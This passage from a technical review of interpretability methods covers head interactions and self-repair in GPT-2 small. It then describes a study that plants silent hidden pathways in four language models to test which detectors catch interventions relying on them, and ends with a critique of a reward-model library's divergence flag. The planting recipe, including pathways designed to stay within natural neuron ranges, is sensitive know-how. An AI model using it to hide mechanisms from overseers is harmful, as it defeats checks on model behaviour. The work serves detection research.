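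Relying on denoising alone also removes the interaction from the score, and with it most of the heads that detect repetition. Testing groups of heads together would be more thorough. If we write $E(A)$ for the effect of corrupting the heads in $A$ during the clean run, two heads give

$$E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B).$$

The cross-interaction, xINT, is how much one head's effect changes once the other is corrupted. It is −1 in the AND circuit, where neither part matters without the other, and +1 in the OR circuit, where each part matters only when the other is corrupted. Larger groups have an interaction term for each subset of two or more heads. For 144 heads, there are more than $10^{43}$ such subsets, too many to measure.

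Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose keeping INT as a diagnostic. A researcher runs the intervention in both directions and reports both scores and their difference. A large difference is a warning that the head's importance depends on the prompt or on other heads, and the researcher can use its sign to decide what to look for, then test selected groups. Computing the scores takes little compute because each head needs only four outputs per pair of prompts, two of which are the same for every head.

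The sign of INT can be ambiguous, though. The heads that detect repetition and the heads that push towards the wrong name both have positive INT, but they interact in opposite ways with the heads between them. All 36 pairs involving repetition-detecting heads had negative cross-interactions, while all eight pairs involving heads that push towards the wrong name had positive ones. INT was also easier to interpret here than it would be elsewhere, because earlier researchers had worked hard to establish what these heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that other models and tasks may not divide into such clear groups.

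### When other parts compensate

Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network compensate for damage, as the backup does in Mueller's example of pre-emption. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 2 once the component is missing. Ablating the component lowers the logit difference by 1, or by 3 if the researcher also holds the backup at its original value of 0. The drop of 1 measures how much the model depends on the component, while the drop of 3 measures what the component normally contributes.

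In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the three main copying heads together and measured how much the effect of other heads changed:

| Head | Effect with the copying heads intact | Effect with them corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Layer 11, head 2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The last two heads normally work against the correct name, but they begin to support it once the copying heads are disabled. Self-repair therefore doesn't require a backup head that stays inactive until needed, because a head that stops opposing the correct name has the same effect on the total.

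Self-repair is also easy to overdiagnose. Earlier researchers had labelled eight heads as backups, four of which behave like the main copying heads. Three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the copying heads were intact, although their negative INT had suggested redundancy. The eight heads also explain little of the very low noising score of head 9 in layer 9. That head's cross-interactions with them add up to about 0.3, while the gap between its two scores is 2.28. Most of the gap must come from other heads, larger groups, or the difference between the two prompts.

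MLPs can also compensate for each other. For a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should favour endings above 32. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered its preference for such endings by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Earlier researchers had described these MLPs mainly as a chain in which each depends on the ones before it, but in a pure chain, ablating both should lower the preference by less than the sum.

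Other parts of a network can also respond in a way that makes the damage worse. Corrupting the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favour the correct name by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but favour the wrong name by 1.08 when it is corrupted. Attributing the whole 4.75 to the circuit would therefore include harm that the other heads cause only when the circuit is corrupted.

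## Whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected, and how common they are

Grant and colleagues had no general method to recognise when an intervention produces the predicted answer through computation that the network doesn't use on natural inputs. To test such a method, researchers need interventions whose mechanism they already know, and ordinary language models don't provide them. In a preprint from September 2026, Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models and checked which detectors could identify the interventions that relied on those pathways.

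### Planting a pathway that stays silent

Other benchmarks use transformers built around a known circuit. Liu and Chen instead make a small addition to a pretrained model, leaving the model's learned computation unchanged.

A planted unit sits in an MLP a few layers after the intervention. It reads the input to that MLP at the last word of the prompt, $x$, along some direction $u$, and outputs

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{benchmark prompts}}(u\cdot x) + \delta$$

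The threshold $b$ exceeds the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt by a margin $\delta$, so the unit outputs zero on all of them. The margin is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of $u \cdot x$. Suppose $u \cdot x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 2 on the benchmark, and $\delta = 0.5$. Then $b = 2.5$, and an intervention that pushes $u \cdot x$ to 3.5 gives $a = 1$. Liu and Chen usually set the output weights so that exceeding $b$ by one standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3, which is often enough to change the answer.

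Each altered model has 24 of these units. Half of them read directions with a lot of variance, which an intervention can trigger by pushing too far along a direction the model does use. The other half read directions along which the activity hardly varies, like the dormant direction of Makelov and colleagues. The planted units come in four families, which differ in what they drive:

| Family | What the planted units drive | What becomes unusual |
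|---|---|---|
| Silent | The output, through new units | A unit that is normally zero becomes active |
| Hijack | One existing MLP neuron with a large effect on the answer | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Single neurons leave their natural ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, with limits that keep each in its natural range | Only the combination of values |

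Liu and Chen call the first three families "unit-visible" because a researcher could notice them by checking one neuron at a time. They expected their detector to work on these, and they regard the in-range family as the real test.

The four models are GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks are subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing *he* or *she* after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, each a combination of model, task, layer, word position, pathway family and random seed.

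The interventions include full patches, difference vectors at up to five times their length, and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen compare the logit difference with the planted units on and off. If an intervention gives a logit difference of +2 towards the intended answer with the units on, but −1 with them off, it is a wrong-mechanism success. If switching them off leaves +0.5, the planted units supplied three-quarters of the logit difference, but the intervention would have succeeded without them. Liu and Chen call an intervention "pathway-dominated" when the planted units supply more than half of the logit difference, so the label covers both cases.

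These labels are exact only for the planted pathways. If an intervention works through a hidden pathway that the model already had, the benchmark counts it as genuine. The planted units are inactive on the benchmark's templated sentences, but some might become active on other ordinary text.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each intervention a score, which is higher the more suspicious the intervention looks. Liu and Chen summarise its performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2 and two genuine ones score 4 and 1, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and below 0.5 the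 detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong-mechanism successes are, so most warnings can be false even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 successes use the wrong mechanism. A detector that catches nine of them and flags 5% of the other 990 will raise about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are false.

### Distance from natural activity

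The simplest detectors measure how far the altered activity is from natural activity at the layer of the intervention. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural state. Local-PCA distance, which Grant and colleagues also use, is the distance to a flat surface fitted to a group of neighbouring natural states. Liu and Chen fit this surface to 30 neighbours, keeping the directions that account for 95% of the variance among them.

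Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that activity varies more in some directions than in others. With $\mu$ for the mean of the natural activity and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix, it is

$$D = \sqrt{(\hat h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\hat h-\mu)}$$

When the directions are uncorrelated, this measure divides the distance along each direction by the standard deviation along that direction, then combines the results. A departure of a given length therefore counts for more along a weakly represented feature than along a strongly represented one.

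The measures can disagree. In the invented layer with four natural states, steering with $\alpha=5$ produced (30, 0). The nearest natural state is (6, 0), so the nearest-neighbour distance is 24. The standard deviations are 3 and 1, so the Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\approx 9.1$. But the local-PCA distance is zero, because the flat surface through the four states is the whole plane, which contains (30, 0).

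Grant and colleagues suggest a practical check, Algorithm 1, that goes further by testing whether the departure from such a surface changes the output when added to other natural states. Liu and Chen add the departure to the activity on 32 natural prompts and take the largest change in the logit difference as the score. Unlike a plain distance, the algorithm ignores departures in directions that have no effect. However, it does not test the departure together with the rest of the altered state, so a pathway that responds only when both are present could remain inactive throughout the test.

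### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

The detector that Liu and Chen propose examines the layers after the intervention. They call it Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), and it measures how much of the decision depends on later neurons being outside their natural range:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1% to the 99.9% quantile.
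2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Run it again, and move any neuron outside the range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Work layer by layer, so that each layer responds to the corrected activity from the one before.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |\mathrm{LD}| \text{ on natural prompts}}$$

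Suppose steering a singular sentence towards the plural gives a logit difference of +3. Steering raises one later neuron to 5, although it is always between 0 and 1 on natural plural sentences. Every other neuron stays within its natural range. Each unit of this neuron's activity adds 1 to the logit difference, so clamping it to 1 lowers the logit difference to −1. If the median natural margin is 4, then $\mathrm{HPC} = (3-(-1))/4 = 1$, meaning that the neuron's activity above its natural range added as much to the logit difference as a typical natural margin.

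Now suppose the same extra 4 comes from eight neurons with the same effect on the output, each rising from 0.2 to 0.7. Every neuron stays between 0 and 1, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is zero, which is the difficulty with the in-range family. Clamping would also miss case 2 in the ReLU network of Grant and colleagues, because the active unit there has a value that also occurs in a natural class A state.

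Liu and Chen tried four versions of HPC. One clamps only neurons active in fewer than 1% of natural runs, which is close to the check on active units that Grant and colleagues recommend. Another, the one in the example, clamps every neuron. The other two move each layer's activity to a flat surface before clamping. One fits the surface to all natural activity for the answer, and the other fits it to only the 30 nearest natural states. These two versions can in principle respond to unusual combinations of activity, because a combination may lie far from the surface even if each neuron is within its range.

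### Which detectors worked

Distance at the layer of the intervention did not help identify wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activity than genuine ones were. On verb agreement, the AUROCs were 0.20 to 0.62. The table gives averages over configurations for the pronoun task, with a range where the three unit-visible families differ.

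| Model and pathway | Local-PCA distance | Algorithm 1 | HPC, all neurons clamped | HPC, local surface first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unit-visible | 0.35–0.40 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.82–0.86 |
| GPT-2, in-range | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, unit-visible | 0.35–0.38 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, in-range | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, unit-visible | 0.34–0.43 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.82–0.88 |
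| Pythia-6.9B, in-range | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unit-visible | 0.21–0.31 | 0.62–0.86 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in-range | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking intervention change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. If so, a short distance is a sign that a success in this benchmark depends on a planted pathway. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.21 into 0.79, but this wouldn't work reliably, because the AUROC was close to 0.5 on verb agreement in the two Pythia models. When Liu and Chen used the same distances to predict whether the planted pathways dominated the decision across all interventions, including failures, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. Distance therefore gives some information about whether an intervention triggers a pathway, but not about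 which successes depend on one.

Local-PCA distance did no better than nearest-neighbour distance, and their scores differed by at most 0.02. This is probably because a surface through 30 points has at most 29 dimensions, while the activity of these models has 768 or more, so nearly all of a typical departure lies outside the surface.

Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases, but its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model, task and pathway. Algorithm 1's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. Algorithm 1 had done well in a small synthetic network, where Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of harmful interventions. At that threshold, the three distances wrongly flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless departures, while Algorithm 1 flagged 4%. HPC flagged none, because it is always zero for a departure that doesn't affect later layers.

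Clamping every neuron gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for the unit-visible families across all four models and both tasks. The result for the silent family is close to circular, because a silent unit's natural range is zero. Clamping therefore switches the unit off, which is nearly the same operation Liu and Chen used to define the right answer. The hijack and distributed families are better evidence, because there HPC has to limit neurons that the model also uses naturally. Clamping only the rarely active neurons failed on those two families, with scores of 0.51 to 0.77. A check for newly active units would therefore miss many pathways that work by overdriving units that are already active.

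Measuring the effect on the decision also matters. Liu and Chen tried a simpler detector that measures how unusual the later activity is without clamping anything. It scored 0.57 to 0.94 among successes in the unit-visible families, usually below HPC, presumably because later activity can be unusual without contributing to the answer.

The in-range family remains mostly unsolved. Clamping every neuron scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the activity to the local surface first raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models, and to 0.85 on verb agreement in Qwen. But on pronouns it scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, which is close to guessing. The Qwen pronoun score is uncertain because only 6 of its 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

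#### How stable the scores are

The averages weight each configuration equally. Liu and Chen also report a pooled score, converting each detector's scores to ranks within each configuration and then combining all the interventions. For pronouns in GPT-2, pooling lowers HPC from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77 on the unit-visible families.

Pooling can lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose two configurations are equally large, and wrong-mechanism successes make up 80% of the successes in one and 5% in the other. A detector that ranks the successes perfectly within each configuration would still rank many wrong-mechanism successes in the first below many genuine ones in the second, and its pooled AUROC would be about 0.71. The lower pooled figures therefore don't prove that HPC fails within an experiment, but they are a reason not to compare its ranks across experiments.

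A more serious concern is that the results for a single configuration can change considerably from run to run. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics card. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853. HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and Algorithm 1's fell from 0.72 to 0.51. They attribute these changes to small numerical differences in the principal directions and in DAS training.

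The main contrast, between measuring distance at the intervention and clamping later neurons, is more consistent across random seeds. For every unit-visible family in the three larger models, the average HPC score in each seed was at least 0.26 above that of local-PCA distance. Small differences between detectors in the table mean little, but this gap is far too large to be explained by variation between seeds.

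### DAS and planted shortcuts

DAS adjusts its direction until patching gives the predicted answer, regardless of which mechanism in the network produces it. When Liu and Chen trained it on four models of different sizes with unit-visible pathways, those pathways dominated 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task, depending on the model.

The shortcuts also made DAS look better. In every model, DAS succeeded more often on the pronoun task with unit-visible pathways than with in-range ones, which it used much less. In GPT-2, the success rate was 87% to 91% with unit-visible pathways and 68% with in-range ones. In Qwen, it was 33% to 39% and 16%, respectively. A researcher who picked the direction with the highest interchange intervention accuracy would have picked the less faithful one.

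The problem was smaller for verb agreement, at least in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. The unit-visible pathways dominated 0.2% to 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2. The share was higher in the other models: 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. The four models differ in training and architecture as well as size, so this comparison doesn't show that scale itself makes DAS more likely to use a shortcut.

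Training DAS on the original model doesn't fully prevent this either. Liu and Chen took directions learned without planted pathways and applied them at up to four times their normal strength. On pronouns, the unit-visible pathways still dominated 39% to 63% of the successes in the Pythia models and 31% to 60% in Qwen. The search could not have favoured the planted units, so overshooting along a natural direction must have been enough to trigger them.

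#### Searching where the feature should not be

Liu and Chen also tested for illusions with a restricted version of DAS, which was barred from using the 32 directions with the most variance at the intervention site and the direction that DAS found in the original model. If the excluded directions contain the whole feature, any success must come from something other than the feature.

On pronouns in GPT-2, restricted DAS succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with unit-visible pathways, and the pathways dominated every success. This reproduces the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, but with a known cause. On verb agreement in the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples, but the planted pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of the successes. This is probably because the model's own signal for number extends beyond the 32 strongest directions. Success in a restricted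 search is therefore not enough to establish an illusion, because removing the strongest directions may leave part of a real feature behind.

#### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

If DAS uses shortcuts because its training objective rewards only the answer, changing the objective should help. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{later}}, \qquad \lambda = 5$$

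They compute $D_{\text{later}}$ by fitting a flat surface to each later layer's natural activity for the answer that the patch should produce. They then measure how far the patched run's activity is from each surface, relative to its size, and average over the layers. Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss instead penalises the patched state at the intervention layer.

They tested the penalty on GPT-2, with the intervention in layer 2 and the pathways in layer 4. On pronouns, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes dominated by the unit-visible pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, but lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The model's own mechanism could therefore produce nearly all the right answers, although DAS hardly used it without the penalty.

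The penalty was much less effective for restricted DAS. With hijack pathways, it cut the success rate from 66% to 17%, but with silent pathways only from 52.5% to 41%. The planted pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. When the search can't reach the real feature, a shortcut may be the only way to lower the loss, even with a large penalty.

It is also unclear whether the penalty works against in-range pathways. None of DAS's successes in these runs relied on such pathways before Liu and Chen added the penalty, so there was nothing to correct. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on the larger models.

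### How common the problem is in unmodified models

The planted pathways show that detectors and search methods can fail, but not how often real models contain such pathways. To estimate this, Liu and Chen ran their interventions on the original models and counted the successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural range supplies more than a typical natural margin. For all models except Pythia-1.4B, they added a third task, the two-name sentences that Makelov and colleagues used.

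For full patches, difference vectors, DAS, and DAS mixed with a random direction, the share was at most 0.8% for every model and task, and exactly zero in Qwen. The correlation between HPC and local-PCA distance was weak, ranging from −0.15 to 0.21, so the interventions that moved activity furthest were not consistently the ones that relied on unusual later activity.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model, Pythia-6.9B. Liu and Chen excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found, along with the strongest 1, 4 or 32 directions. When they excluded that direction and only the strongest one, the success rate was still 24% to 33%, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The successful interventions probably used parts of the natural signal that the excluded directions didn't cover.

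In Qwen, restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of verb-agreement examples, but about 30% of those successes had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 with one direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four). On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on the two-name sentences there were none.

The 30% is a share of successes. The success rate was 6%, so wrong-mechanism successes made up about 2% of all attempts. They all came from one site, the last word at layer 20. The two counts for verb agreement come from very similar searches at that site, so they are hardly independent. Full patches and difference vectors produced no wrong-mechanism successes there, and 2 of ordinary DAS's 808 successes were of this kind.

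Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody planted a pathway and the true mechanism is unknown. When they clamped only rarely active neurons, no case had an HPC above 1. The unusual activity must therefore come mainly from neurons that the model normally uses but the intervention drove too far. The HPC remained above 1 in about two-thirds of the cases in the version that uses a surface fitted to all natural activity, and in about half in the version with local surfaces.

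An HPC above 1 also doesn't mean the answer would have been different without the unusual activity. If the median natural margin is 4 and clamping lowers a logit difference from +16 to +8, HPC is 2 but the answer stays the same. If clamping changes the difference from +1 to −1, the answer flips but HPC is only 0.5. This matters for Qwen because the candidate interventions had larger decision margins than full patches at the same site. Reporting how often clamping reverses the answer would match the definition of a wrong-mechanism success more closely. Self-repair also adds uncertainty because later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

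#### What the check would miss

Liu and Chen tested how informative a result near zero is by applying the same threshold to models with planted pathways, where they knew which successes used the wrong mechanism. The threshold detected 80% to 94% of these successes in the unit-visible families but at most 2.6% in the in-range family.

If the check catches at least 80% of unit-visible cases and flags 0.8% of successes, then unit-visible pathways account for at most roughly 1% of successes, ignoring sampling error. In-range pathways could be far more common. If they produced 20% of all successes, the check would flag about $0.20 \times 0.026 \approx 0.5\%$ of successes, which is within the observed range. The near-zero result is therefore good evidence against unit-visible pathways on these tasks, but almost no evidence about in-range pathways.

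In-range pathways may be less of a danger to DAS. On pronouns, they dominated at most 25% of its successes, compared with at least 81% for unit-visible pathways. But the in-range share reached 38% for verb agreement in Qwen, and these pathways were artificial, with output weights ten times larger to make up for the limits on each neuron. A pathway that arose in training might be easier or harder to trigger.

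The check has other gaps. It clamps only MLP neurons at the last word, so it can miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. In the two largest models, it covers only every second MLP layer after the intervention. Liu and Chen take the natural ranges from the same templated sentences that they use for the interventions. A neuron outside its range for sentences about kings and queens may be well within its range for English as a whole, but the check would still count its activity as unnatural.

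### A divergence flag in a software library

Researchers can already get automatic warnings about unnatural patches. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training to reflect human preferences. One module patches activity between a response that people preferred and one they did not, and measures the change in the score. According to the library's PyPI page, the module flags patches whose unnatural activity may make causal claims unreliable.

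The module fits a Gaussian distribution to the natural activity of each component and computes the Mahalanobis distance $D$ of the patched activity. By default, it flags any patch with $D > 2$. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score between the two responses, and "harmless" otherwise. It also computes a reliability score for each run, equal to one minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and warns the user if the score is below 0.7.

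A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, since a Gaussian variable is more than two standard deviations from its mean less than 5% of the time. But $D^2$ adds up the squared standardised distances in all $d$ dimensions. Each of these averages 1 on natural activity, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = d, \qquad D \approx \sqrt d$$

Even with ten dimensions, about 95% of natural Gaussian activity has $D>2$. The reward models that Nadaf studies have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical distance is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nadaf gives the threshold in units of $\sigma$ but does not mention scaling by the number of dimensions. Unless the code rescales the distance, practically every patch will be flagged, including one that replaces a component's activity with an ordinary natural value.

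If every patch is flagged, those with large effects are labelled "pernicious" and the rest "harmless", whatever their mechanism. In one example with the Skywork reward model, the largest patching effects were 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1, while the average difference in score for that kind of response was 6.4. These three components would almost certainly count as pernicious, even though patching identifies them as the most important. The reliability score would have the same problem. If 20 of a model's 64 components had effects above 10%, the score would be 0.69 and the run would get a warning, even if every patch had worked through the model's normal computation.

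The distribution is also hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than 4,096 samples or regularised, and the choice can change $D$ considerably. Nadaf doesn't report testing the flag against known mechanisms, and describes the module as a partial mitigation.

Researchers could set a better threshold by computing $D$ for natural activity that they had not used to fit the distribution, and flagging only patches above, say, the 99th percentile. This would fix the false alarms, but it wouldn't make $D$ a good detector of wrong mechanisms. Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 in the experiments of Liu and Chen, and in Qwen it ranked most wrong-mechanism successes from unit-visible pathways as *less* suspicious than genuine ones. Researchers who call a patch pernicious whenever it has a large effect and a large distance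 can also misclassify a faithful patch. In the copying network of Makelov and colleagues, for example, patching the unit that carries the signal has a large effect and produces a state that never occurs naturally.

The module also measures distance at the patched component, where ordinary patching is unlikely to cause a problem. When the replacement comes from the other response, the model really produced the component's new activity. The combination of that activity with the rest of the run may be unnatural, but this appears only once later layers combine the two. A distance for the patched component alone cannot measure it, whatever the threshold. Clamping later neurons, as HPC does, at least tests the part of the network where the mismatch would have its effect.
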